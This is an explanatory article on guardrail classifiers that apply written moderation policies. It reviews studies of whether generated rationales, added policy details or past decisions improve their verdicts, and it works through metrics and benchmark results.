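# Do generated rationales improve classifiers that enforce written policies?

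## How a classifier receives a policy and produces a verdict

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model to check what users type and what the chatbot answers. This second model, which developers call a guardrail or guardian model, is a classifier. It reads a text and gives a verdict that the text either complies with a policy or violates it. A policy is a written set of one or more rules about what a text may or may not contain or do. Some rules concern serious harm, such as a ban on instructions for building weapons. Others matter only to one business, such as a ban on promising refunds.

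A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy as part of its input each time it judges a text. It can give a verdict immediately or first write a rationale, a passage that works out or justifies the verdict. Researchers disagree about whether the rationale makes the verdict more accurate. This matters in practice because writing a rationale takes time and computing power for every message a service checks.

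### A worked example

Suppose a shop wants to check its chatbot against three rules. The classifier receives one input with three parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the chatbot violates any rule of the policy. End your answer with VIOLATION or SAFE. |
| Policy | (1) Do not give discounts. (2) Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days. (3) Do not tell one customer about another customer's orders. |
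| Text to judge | On 20 May a customer writes, "The kettle I ordered on 2 March has started to leak, can I send it back?" and the chatbot replies, "Sorry to hear that! I've approved your return and will email you a label." |

The first two rules come from a collection that *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) assembled to train a classifier on thousands of different policies. The rest of the example is fictional. The order is 79 days old, so the chatbot has broken rule 2.

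In label-only mode the classifier's whole answer is "VIOLATION". In rationale mode it might write:

> Rule 1 concerns discounts, and the chatbot offered none. Rule 2 allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. The customer ordered on 2 March and wrote on 20 May, which is 79 days later, and the chatbot approved the return anyway. That violates rule 2. Rule 3 does not apply, since no other customer comes up. VIOLATION

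Real products format the input in much the same way. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an interface to OpenAI's policy-conditioned classifier of that name. The policy goes into the system message, which normally holds a chatbot's standing instructions, and the text to judge goes into the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the policy define its key terms and give short examples of content that violates it and content that doesn't.

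Breaking a single rule is enough for a violation, so the classifier has to check every rule, and checking them all at once is difficult. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that read the policy in their input, compares judging a whole policy at once with judging each rule separately. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 23.6% on whole policies and 52.4% rule by rule.

### Fixed categories and Llama Guard

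Traditional safety classifiers do not receive a policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which people label thousands of texts under a policy and the classifier infers the boundary between allowed and prohibited texts from those labels. If the shop extended its return period to 90 days, it would need new labels and another round of training, whereas with a policy-conditioned classifier it would change one number in the input. OpenAI concedes, however, that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

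Llama Guard, released by Meta in December 2023, falls between the two designs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) wrote a taxonomy of six harm categories, including violence and hate, sexual content and criminal planning. Meta's red team used it to label 13,997 prompts and responses. The researchers used three quarters of these for supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples that contain the desired output) of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each input listed the categories, with notes on what each forbids and allows, followed by the conversation. The model answered "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it named the categories. Because the verdict was the first token (the unit of text a language model generates at each step), developers could use its probability as a score.

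Llama Guard's input included a list of categories that served as something like a policy, and its training was meant to make the model use that list. For some examples, the researchers deleted every violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so the right answer for a conversation depended on the list. This trained the model to ignore categories missing from the list. It did not train the model to apply unfamiliar categories, because every list in training was a subset of the same six.

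Llama Guard's results on other taxonomies fit that description. Inan and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which uses different categories, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with no adaptation, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the input, and 0.872 with descriptions and two to four examples for each category. Most of this performance did not depend on adding the new categories, probably because the two taxonomies cover many of the same harms. Rules like the shop's have no such overlap. When Hoover and colleagues gave the later Llama Guard 3 custom policies of that kind as an extra category, its F1 (a combined measure of accuracy, explained below) was 13.1%. Llama Guard is therefore a fixed-taxonomy classifier in practice, because a developer can enter other categories but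 cannot rely on the results without retraining it.

### The two modes as formulas

Write *p* for the policy, *x* for the text to judge, *r* for the rationale and *y* for the verdict. In label-only mode the classifier computes the probability of each verdict directly from the policy and the text:

$$P(y \mid p, x)$$

In rationale mode it first samples a rationale, and the verdict then depends on that rationale too:

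$$r \sim P(r \mid p, x), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid p, x, r)$$

The same model can give different answers in the two modes. In rationale mode, the overall probability of a verdict is an average over all the rationales the model might write, $\sum_r P(r \mid p, x)\,P(y \mid p, x, r)$. This average need not equal the probability the model assigns to the verdict when it answers immediately. Rationale mode also requires more computation, since a 100-token rationale adds 100 generation steps before the verdict.

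The rationale *r* can affect the verdict *y* only if it comes first, because a language model generates each token from the tokens before it and does not go back to change one. If the classifier had opened with "SAFE" and only then counted the 79 days, the recorded verdict would still be "SAFE". Some developers have written prompts that seem to overlook this. The prompt that Hoover and colleagues reproduce for ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No", and then asks for a step-by-step check "to be sure we answer correctly". *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models to give reasons with their answers, puts the rationale first so that it can influence the answer. Text after a verdict can matter only if a new verdict follows it. The model card *SingGuard 8b GGUF* describes an immediate signal from the first token and, where needed, further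 reasoning that leads to a second and final judgment.

Training on text that follows the verdict can still affect later verdicts, because it changes the model's weights. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, using three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. They trained three small models on answers alone, on rationales followed by answers, and on answers followed by rationales. Putting the rationale after the answer worked better than putting it before in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, GPT-2 scored 63.1% with answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the rationale last. A model trained with the rationale last can stop as soon as it has answered, so the gain requires no extra computation when the model is used.

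GPT-2 still scored 69.6% when the rationales came after the answer with their words in random order, but its score fell to 34.6% when the shuffled rationales came before the answer. The models' gain from rationales after the answer therefore did not come from practice in step-by-step argument. These were question-answering tasks and models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer, so the result shows that such an effect can exist, but not how large it would be in moderation.

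### What a rationale could contribute

A rationale might help as a training signal, as extra computation before the verdict, or as an explanation for people. Published comparisons often don't distinguish between these uses, though each needs its own test.

Wadhwa and colleagues isolated the training signal. The corresponding test for a moderation classifier is to train one model on rationales and another on verdicts alone, then run both in label-only mode. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, built a classifier that allows this test. Half of its training examples contained a rationale and half did not, and a marker in the input indicated which kind of answer to give. When it gave only a verdict, it did somewhat better on safety benchmarks than a classifier trained only on verdicts.

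When people say that a model "reasons", most have in mind the extra computation that a rationale allows. The classifier generates the rationale from the policy and the text, so the rationale adds no evidence about the right verdict, but it can make the verdict easier to compute. For example, subtracting one date from another and comparing the result with 60 is simpler in written steps than in a single pass through the network.

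Whether moderation usually needs such steps is disputed. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same 127,465 examples, one to write a rationale before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Average F1 on public moderation benchmarks was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without. The first version both learned from rationales and wrote them when classifying, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the training signal and the extra computation, which was negligible. The benchmarks covered general harm, with no custom policy in the input. Na expects rationales to be more useful for policies that take several steps to apply, and the kettle example is a small case of this.

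Na also argues that the rationale only justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When GuardReasoner, a published classifier, wrote new rationales for the same inputs, the verdict changed on only about 5% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because verdicts would be just as stable if the rationales corrected the same mistaken first impression every time. In a more direct test, a simple probe of the model's internal state put its confidence that a text was harmful at about 0.67 both near the start of the rationale and at the verdict.

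An explanation can be useful even if accuracy stays the same. A moderator can see which rule the classifier applied, and the shop can find out that a rule is badly worded. For this purpose, the classifier can write the rationale after the verdict and only on request, but the rationale has to be right. *ConsisGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can fail. A rationale that counted 49 days between 2 March and 20 May would misapply the policy. One that counted 79 days and noted the breach would apply the policy correctly, but would contradict its own verdict if it ended in "SAFE".

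### Where training rationales come from

Most moderation datasets contain texts and labels but no rationales. Developers usually obtain rationales through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs or internal states of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher writes a rationale for each example, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the smaller model to reproduce the rationale and the verdict.

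In many projects the teacher already knows the answer. Sreedhar and colleagues gave their teacher, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the harm taxonomy, the conversation and the correct label, and asked it to reason about why that label applied. *ConsisGuard* uses the same arrangement. With *y\** for the correct label, the training rationale comes from

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid p, x, y^*)$$

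while the finished classifier has to write its rationale from *p* and *x* alone. The teacher argues towards a known conclusion, and the classifier must find the conclusion for itself.

Giving the teacher the label keeps its own misjudgments out of the training data, but if the label is wrong, the teacher writes a persuasive case for the wrong verdict. The rationale can also leak the label. Sreedhar and colleagues read 100 rationales by hand, found that some openly mentioned the label the teacher had received, and filtered such passages out. *ConsisGuard* goes further and discards rationales that misapply the policy or fail to support the verdict. With either filter, the teacher still starts from the answer. A classifier trained on such text may learn to settle on a verdict early and then justify it. That would fit Na's observations, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

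GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, doesn't need a teacher's rationale. The model writes several answers to the same input, each with its own rationale, and a scoring rule rewards those with the correct verdict. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose six of eight answers correctly call the kettle dialogue a violation and get 1 point each, while the other two get 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a weight of (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. If all eight give the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. Because the rule scores only the verdict, a bad argument for the right verdict gets the same reward as a good one, unless the developer also scores the argument.

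### How new is an "unseen" policy?

The main attraction of a policy-conditioned classifier is that it should work on policies absent from its training data. Researchers call all of these unseen, but they can be new to very different degrees. Suppose that a classifier has trained on standard harm categories and on the shop's 60-day rule:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording | Refuse a return if the customer ordered more than 60 days ago. |
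| The rule, in a familiar subject | Offer an exchange before approving a return. |
| The subject | Refer a patient who mentions chest pain to a nurse. |
| What the policy permits, against the training taxonomy | Allow slurs in dialogue for a game's villains. |

A high score on reworded rules does not predict high scores on the other rows. In one experiment, *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from the training half of a benchmark called PolicyGuardBench to a small classifier's training data. The classifier's score on the test half, which has different examples from the same field, rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two benchmarks from other fields rose only slightly.

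Policies that contradict the training taxonomy are a particularly useful test, because a classifier that relies on its training instead of the policy will reach the wrong verdict. Sreedhar and colleagues use the CoSApien set, which includes policies that tolerate slurs in games or graphic descriptions in legal work. The DynaGuard test set also has a group of such policies, which permit, for example, anatomical terms in a medical setting.

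A policy can also be unfamiliar in its structure. *SafePyramid* starts with independent rules, adds exceptions and conditions at the next level, and ends with whole frameworks that the models are unlikely to have seen. Nearly all the models tested, including the strongest general-purpose ones, scored lower at each successive level.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a classifier judges 1,000 texts, of which 100 are violations. It flags 90 texts, 80 of them rightly.

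| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliant texts | 10 | 890 | 900 |

Precision, the share of flagged texts that are true violations, is 80/90, or 0.89. Recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or 0.84. The false positive rate, the share of compliant texts that the classifier wrongly flags, is 10/900, or 1.1%. Plain accuracy would be 97%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

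F1 depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were violations, the same recall and false positive rate would give 8 correct flags and 11 false ones. Precision would drop to 0.42 and F1 to 0.55. Test sets usually contain far more violations than real traffic, so a classifier with a high benchmark F1 can still produce more false alarms than a moderation team can handle.

For this reason some researchers fix the false positive rate first. They raise the score at which the classifier flags a text until it wrongly flags only, for example, 1% of compliant texts, and then measure recall. Classifiers with similar F1 scores can differ widely in recall measured this way. Na compared a small label-only classifier with GuardReasoner-1B, which writes rationales. Their average F1 scores were 82.90 and 82.05, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the label-only classifier caught 44.8%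 of violations and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. The two also differ in size and architecture, so rationales alone may not explain the gap.

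## Bluesky and Reddit rules: what to include in the classifier's input

If the shop's policy banned "late returns" without saying how late, the classifier could not work out the 60-day limit by writing a rationale. Some errors that look like poor reasoning may therefore come from missing information. Two studies from 2026 varied what the classifier reads rather than whether it writes a rationale.

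### Bluesky's policy in three parts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, introduced ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Many of the posts contain images as well as text. They fall into four groups of 1,000:

| Group | Selection | Violations found by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A sample of all posts from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
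| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, in equal numbers for nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organizations | 0% |

Two of the researchers judged each post independently, and a third settled most of their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. The annotators worked from Bluesky's label definitions, but after a pilot they added their own rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. None of them was a professional moderator.

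The researchers divided the policy into labels, purpose and details. The labels (242 words) define each kind of content, such as "threat" or "rude". The purpose (1,574 words) is Bluesky's Community Guidelines, which cover principles such as safety and respect. The paper calls this part the "rationale", but Bluesky wrote it, not the classifier. The details (1,198 words) set out each label's scope and exceptions. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers had a language model compile most of the details from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

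Twelve general-purpose models that accept text and images then judged the posts using the labels alone, the labels and purpose, the labels and details, or all three. The details mattered most, roughly halving the share of posts the models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. With the whole policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

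The "rude" label helps explain the gain. Its definition covers "crude language", so a post that swears about a cancelled train seems to violate it. The details exempt crude language that doesn't attack a person or group. The annotators had also treated strong language without a target as safe, so a model given only the definition lacked a convention they were applying. More reasoning about the same 242 words could at best have produced a guess at the exemption. The gain is also partly specific to this benchmark, because details that matched the annotators' conventions less closely would have helped less.

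Few verdicts had to change for F1 to improve. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict with all four inputs on 95% of the random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. Only about 25 of those 1,000 posts were violations, so removing 20 false alarms could raise precision considerably. A single violation also changes recall by about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little here.

Adding the policy purpose to the labels had a smaller effect. It raised F1, mainly for the Qwen models, and most models flagged fewer posts. When the input already included the details, adding the purpose slightly increased flagging again in some models. These results don't isolate the effect of giving a classifier the reason for a rule, because the Community Guidelines also contain dozens of prohibitions and exceptions, such as one that permits violent content from professional combat sports.

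### Why the policy did not rescue Llama Guard 4

Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's fixed-taxonomy classifier. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's labels and details. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard 4 is based on, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

Llama Guard 4 had the relevant rules in its input, so missing information cannot explain this gap. Adding the policy made it flag fewer harmless posts but raised its recall only from 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.83 for Scout. It often failed to flag targeted insults and non-sexual nudity, both of which Bluesky's labels cover. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on a fixed taxonomy had made the model hard to steer with a new policy. That fits the earlier Llama Guard results, but Scout is also much larger, which may account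 for part of the difference.

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier trained to accept different policies, did no better. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.13, against 0.35 for a larger general-purpose model from the same developer, Mistral. It caught 96% of violations but flagged 34% of all the random posts, so its low F1 came from false alarms. The test procedure may have contributed, because Shieldstral answered a separate question for each of ten labels and one score above 0.5 was enough to flag a post. This gave every harmless post ten chances to be wrongly flagged.

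### Adding past decisions

Moderators also learn a policy from earlier cases. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) measured the effect of giving such cases to a classifier that writes no rationale. System One Models are named after the psychological term for fast, intuitive judgment. They read instructions and text in ordinary language but return only a choice from a list, a probability or a score, so in effect they always work in label-only mode. The study covers Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026 (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026), and Laya, an open-source alternative.

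One test set, from *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,371 pairs of Reddit comments from 1,989 communities, each with its own rules. In each pair, a moderator replied to one comment and cited a rule, while the other comment, from the same discussion, got no such reply. The classifier must name the broken rule or answer "No rules broken". A classifier that always answers "No rules broken" scores 50%.

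The other set, from *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers the 41 guidelines in Facebook's hate-speech policy. Graduate students searched existing datasets for sentences that violate each guideline and used GPT-3 to write more where they found too few. Other annotators checked the matches between sentences and guidelines. The set also includes harmless sentences that resemble the hateful ones.

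Mazzoni and Failla varied three parts of the input separately: the written rules, the past decisions and the list of allowed answers. For the past decisions, they retrieved the five earlier texts closest in meaning to the new one, each with its verdict. On PluRule these had to come from the same community. The list of answers contained either every rule or only the rules broken in the retrieved cases, and always included "No rules broken".

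The list of rules needs separate treatment because a shorter list makes the task easier. The fairest comparison is between $P(y \mid p, x)$ and $P(y \mid p, x, d)$, where *d* stands for the past decisions and both inputs list every rule. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage of violations for which the model named the right rule.

| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
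|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 52.7 (37.1) | 65.1 (62.3) |
| | Laya | 38.1 (1.6) | 36.7 (5.4) |
| PluRule, test set | Jev | 48.4 (35.3) | 53.6 (43.9) |
| | Laya | 35.8 (3.9) | 37.1 (6.3) |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4 (27.6) | 51.6 (54.3) |
| | Laya | 6.2 (10.4) | 15.5 (25.4) |

Jev improved in all three tests, by 12.4, 5.2 and 22.2 percentage points. Its gain on PluRule was smaller across the whole test set than in the six largest communities. A likely reason is that the researchers had no past decisions to retrieve for about 40% of the test pairs. They retrieved cases from the training data, which covers only 861 of the 1,989 communities. Each of the other communities has only one pair, which is in the test set.

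These gaps also show why the list of possible answers matters. When Jev saw past decisions without the written rules, it scored 58.3% on the test set, higher than with both, but it named the right rule for only 26.5% of violations. In communities with no past decisions, the shortened list contained only "No rules broken", which is automatically correct for half of the comments. Someone who looked only at the overall score might therefore conclude, mistakenly, that written rules do harm.

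When a community has no record of past decisions, training the classifier on decisions from other communities may help. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small question-answering models on moderation data from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network. They report that the models work well on communities and rules absent from the training data.

The large gain on HateModerate probably overstates how much past decisions would help in practice. With rules alone, Jev already flagged 98.2% of the violating sentences, so its main difficulty was choosing among 41 overlapping guidelines. In one control, the researchers removed the policy text and replaced the guideline names in the retrieved cases with arbitrary codes. Jev still scored 52.5%, slightly more than with the rules, names and past decisions together, so it could evidently do well by copying the code from a similar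 sentence. Copying is easier on this dataset because Zheng and colleagues' annotators often searched for examples by keyword. For the guideline on comparing people to filth, one annotator searched for "filth" and "dirt", and sentences found this way will often be each other's nearest neighbours.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried past decisions in the Bluesky study, with less favourable results. They replaced the purpose and details with ten earlier posts for each label and ten safe ones. When they chose the most typical posts for each label, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.59, about as well as with the full policy. Choosing the posts most similar to the one under review raised the average false positive rate on random posts across ten models from 13.6% to 28.7%.

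The mix of examples may explain why similar cases helped Jev and hurt these models. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five nearest cases regardless of verdict, so a harmless comment's neighbours could be mostly harmless too. In the Bluesky study, each post came with ten similar violations for every label, while the safe examples came from news organizations, universities and similar accounts. An ordinary post that sounded rude but was harmless would resemble the violations much more than the safe examples.

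### Unclear rules or poor reasoning?

An error in PluRule shows how hard it is to tell a weak rationale from an incomplete policy. In the Santa Monica community, a user told someone who had defended a hotel project, "You must work for Dell", and called Dell "a right wing a-hole". One community rule requires respect for other users, and another bans unfounded accusations that someone is a paid shill. The moderator cited the second rule, but GPT-5.2 chose the first, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

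Kachwala and colleagues attribute the error to the model's fixation on the insult, and the model's rationale never mentions the accusation. But a better rationale might not have fixed the error, because the rules don't specify which one takes precedence when a comment seems to break both. Earlier decisions by the same moderators might show which does. The written rules may also differ from those the moderators applied, because the benchmark matches decisions made before March 2023 to rules collected in November 2025.

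Bluesky's longer policy leaves similar room for disagreement. One post in ModerationBench reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 labelled it safe and cited the allowance for provocative political opinion. Two of the researchers compared the models' verdicts in such disagreements and often differed about which was better (kappa 0.27). The models explained their verdicts only after giving them, so the explanations show which passages can support each verdict but not how the model reached it.

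More policy text is not always enough, however. Jev had every community rule in its input and still scored below 50% on the PluRule test set. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of 2,166 cases that combine images and text, includes a test of whether models can tell when they have enough evidence to decide. Giving models explicit rules or prompting them to reason did not consistently close the gap on that test.

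Past decisions should be most useful for vaguely worded rules, such as a ban on "low-effort" posts. Jev's score on that group was 38.1% with or without past decisions. But the group has only 21 pairs, and the retrieved cases included a violation of the right rule for just 19% of them, so this is a weak test.

Mazzoni and Failla's results do not show whether past decisions can replace a rationale, because neither of their models can write one. Jev with rules and past decisions scored 53.6% on PluRule. GPT-5.2, which wrote out its reasoning but received no past decisions, scored 55.0% when given the rules and the comment without the surrounding discussion. Because the models differ, the similar scores do not show that past decisions and rationales are interchangeable. Testing that would require running one model with and without past decisions, and with and without a rationale. If past decisions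 supply information that the model would otherwise have to infer in its rationale, the rationale should help less once they are in the input.

The Bluesky study includes an ordinary and a reasoning version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it compares their speed and does not analyse how reasoning affected accuracy. With the full policy, the reasoning version took 3.22 seconds for a post with text and one image, while the ordinary version took 0.34 seconds.

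In PluRule, GPT-5.2 with all the available context scored 57.4% at low reasoning effort and 57.6% at high effort. Three Qwen models scored lower in their reasoning versions than in their ordinary ones. The reasoning version of the largest was more likely to find a violation. It named the right rule for 40.3% of violations, compared with 31.6% for the ordinary version, but correctly cleared only 58.6% of compliant comments, compared with 72.9%. Every model in this comparison wrote some free text before its final answer, so the comparison includes no label-only results.

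## NVIDIA's comparison of the same classifier with and without rationales

In May 2025, Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA published a comparison of the same classifier with and without rationales. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the same examples, training one to give only the labels and the other to write a rationale first. Na's later experiment had a similar design and found no difference, but it covered only general harm. Sreedhar and colleagues also tested custom policies, where rationales clearly helped on one of two benchmarks.

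### Training

The examples came from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and chatbot responses with harm labels. Its taxonomy has 13 categories, such as private information, cyberattacks and hate speech. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales with access to the correct labels. The researchers told it not to mention the labels, but it sometimes did, and it also repeated itself and deliberated longer than necessary. They searched for these faults with text patterns and a check for repeated phrases, had a language model judge the rationales, and regenerated the bad ones over several rounds. They acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check whether the remaining rationales were correct.

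Because the whole dataset uses one taxonomy, neither classifier practised switching between policies. The custom policies in the tests were unseen for both.

### The two custom-policy tests

DynaGuardrail is a benchmark from the company Dynamo AI and is unrelated to the DynaGuard classifier. The company writes each policy as a name, a short description, a list of allowed behaviours and a list of disallowed ones (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*). The benchmark's four policies cover general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions). The general safety policy overlaps heavily with the WildGuardMix taxonomy. The bans on financial and tax advice are new, but applying them mostly requires recognizing the topic.

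The other test, CoSApien (CoSA for short), comes from *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024). It has five policies for imaginary users: a game developer, a public prosecutor, a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions, a language-learning service and a film producer. The game developer permits slurs, threats and graphic fights with blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. The publisher prohibits alcohol, so a story about someone opening a bar, harmless in most settings, becomes a problem.

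Each policy comes with 40 prompts, for a total of 200. Some ask only for permitted content, some only for prohibited content, and some for both, such as a duel with wooden swords alongside a sex scene. Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompts to test whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a policy, but Sreedhar and colleagues used them to test whether a classifier can tell which prompts the policy prohibits.

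### Where the gain came from

The table gives average F1. The classifiers in the first two rows were trained on the full training set. The following paragraphs explain the variants in the other rows.

| Training | Answer | Standard safety | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Custom policies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Verdict | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Full rationales | Rationale, verdict | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
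| One-sentence rationales | Rationale, verdict | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Both modes | Verdict | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Both modes | Rationale, verdict | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Rationales raised F1 by 0.009 on standard safety tests and by 0.033 on custom policies. Nearly all of the custom-policy gain came from CoSA, where F1 rose by 0.064, compared with 0.005 on DynaGuardrail.

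Even that 0.005 difference is doubtful, because the label-only classifier's printed average doesn't match its scores. It scored 0.836 on finance, 0.907 on safety, 0.920 on prompt injection and 0.875 on tax, which average 0.885, not the 0.871 printed in the paper. The rationale classifier's printed average does match its scores. With the corrected average, the label-only classifier is slightly ahead on DynaGuardrail, and the overall gain from rationales on custom policies shrinks to about 0.027. Rationales helped on only one of the four policies, finance.

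The gain on standard safety is also uneven. The average covers nine scores, and rationales raised only four of them. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 0.879 to 0.938 on responses from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution. Without those two scores, the average would have fallen slightly.

On CoSA, F1 improved most for the game developer's policy (0.720 to 0.865) and the publisher's (0.850 to 0.947). These two policies account for three quarters of the total gain but together have only 80 prompts. If about half of the prompts are violations, correcting one verdict raises F1 for that policy by about 0.025 and the CoSA average by 0.005. The whole gain would then amount to about 13 corrected verdicts out of 200.

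The gain on CoSA is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A classifier that samples its rationale can reach different verdicts on the same prompt, so Sreedhar and colleagues ran each test four times and averaged the results. The rationale classifier's CoSA score had a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs, which is too small to explain a difference of 0.064 between averages. But this deviation doesn't measure how the result would change with other prompts. A classifier with 85% accuracy on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

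Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.822 on CoSA before any fine-tuning, and training it on labels alone did not improve that score. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's general reasoning, without special moderation training, also scored 0.822. The score rose only when the moderation examples used in training included rationales. Perhaps writing about the listed categories during training makes a classifier more likely to use the text of a policy, though the experiment can't confirm this.

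Sreedhar and colleagues also cite the original WildGuard classifier, which scored only 0.688 on custom policies, as evidence that classifiers without rationales are limited. That comparison is much weaker because WildGuard's input has no place for a policy, so it classified prompts without being given the rules.

### What remains when the rationale is left out

The model trained in both modes, with rationales for half of its examples, shows most clearly how rationales help. Comparing its label-only answers with those of the classifier trained only on labels shows the effect of training on rationales. Its two modes use the same weights, so comparing them shows the effect of writing a rationale before the verdict.

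| Effect on F1 | Standard safety | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales in training, verdict only in use | +0.015 | +0.010 |
| Writing a rationale in use, same model | −0.001 | +0.013 |

On standard safety tests, the whole benefit came from training, and writing the rationale added nothing. The training benefit is larger than the expected variation between training runs. Four rationale classifiers, each trained on a different random set of 5,000 examples, had scores on these tests with a standard deviation of 0.005.

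It is less clear why training on rationales should improve verdicts given without them. The rationales might teach the model which features of a text matter. They might also help in a way that doesn't depend on coherent reasoning. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, rationales placed after the answer helped even when their words were shuffled. Training a version of the NVIDIA model on shuffled or irrelevant rationales would help distinguish between these explanations.

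For custom policies, both effects are about 0.01, which is small for tests of this size. Writing the rationale raised F1 on CoSA from 0.832 to 0.865, a difference of roughly seven verdicts, but lowered it slightly on DynaGuardrail.

Sreedhar and colleagues recommend label-only mode while the taxonomy stays the same and rationale mode for new or altered policies. Their results support a narrower recommendation, because DynaGuardrail's policies were also new to the model and rationales didn't help with them. CoSA's policies differ in that several permit what the training taxonomy prohibits. If this pattern is real, whether a rationale is worth writing depends on how much the policy conflicts with what the classifier learned, and novelty alone is a poor guide to when rationales will help.

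### Shorter rationales

DeepSeek-R1's rationales averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 shorten them to fixed lengths of one to ten sentences and trained a classifier on each version. The classifier trained on one-sentence rationales, which were about 15 tokens long, scored 0.841 on standard safety, the same as with full rationales. This is expected given the results of the model trained in both modes, because if writing a rationale adds nothing on these tests, its length shouldn't matter either.

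On CoSA, the one-sentence classifier scored 0.837 and kept less than a third of the gain. For the publisher and the film producer, it did no better than the label-only classifier. One sentence is long enough to name the relevant category, but it leaves little room to work through a permission and its exceptions.

Generating rationales slows the classifier considerably. On eight A100 GPUs, the label-only classifier took an average of 0.019 seconds per text. Full rationales increased this by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and one-sentence rationales increased it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds. These times come from processing many texts in parallel, so they indicate how much hardware a service needs. A user waiting for a verdict on a single message would notice a much larger delay, because the classifier must generate 300 tokens one after another.

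### Fewer examples, or different ones

Sreedhar and colleagues also argue that rationales reduce the amount of training data a classifier needs. With 5,000 examples, the rationale classifier scored 0.842 on standard safety, as good as with the full dataset. With 500, it scored 0.828 on standard safety and 0.864 on custom policies. The label-only classifier scored 0.845 on custom policies with the full dataset.

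The 0.828 on standard safety in the main results is far from typical of classifiers trained on 500 examples. When the researchers trained four classifiers on different random sets of that size, the average was 0.746, with a standard deviation of 0.016. That average is below the 0.774 that Llama scored without any fine-tuning. Small sets may also have meant too little training, because each classifier made the same number of passes through its data. One with 500 examples therefore received a tenth of the training that one with 5,000 did.

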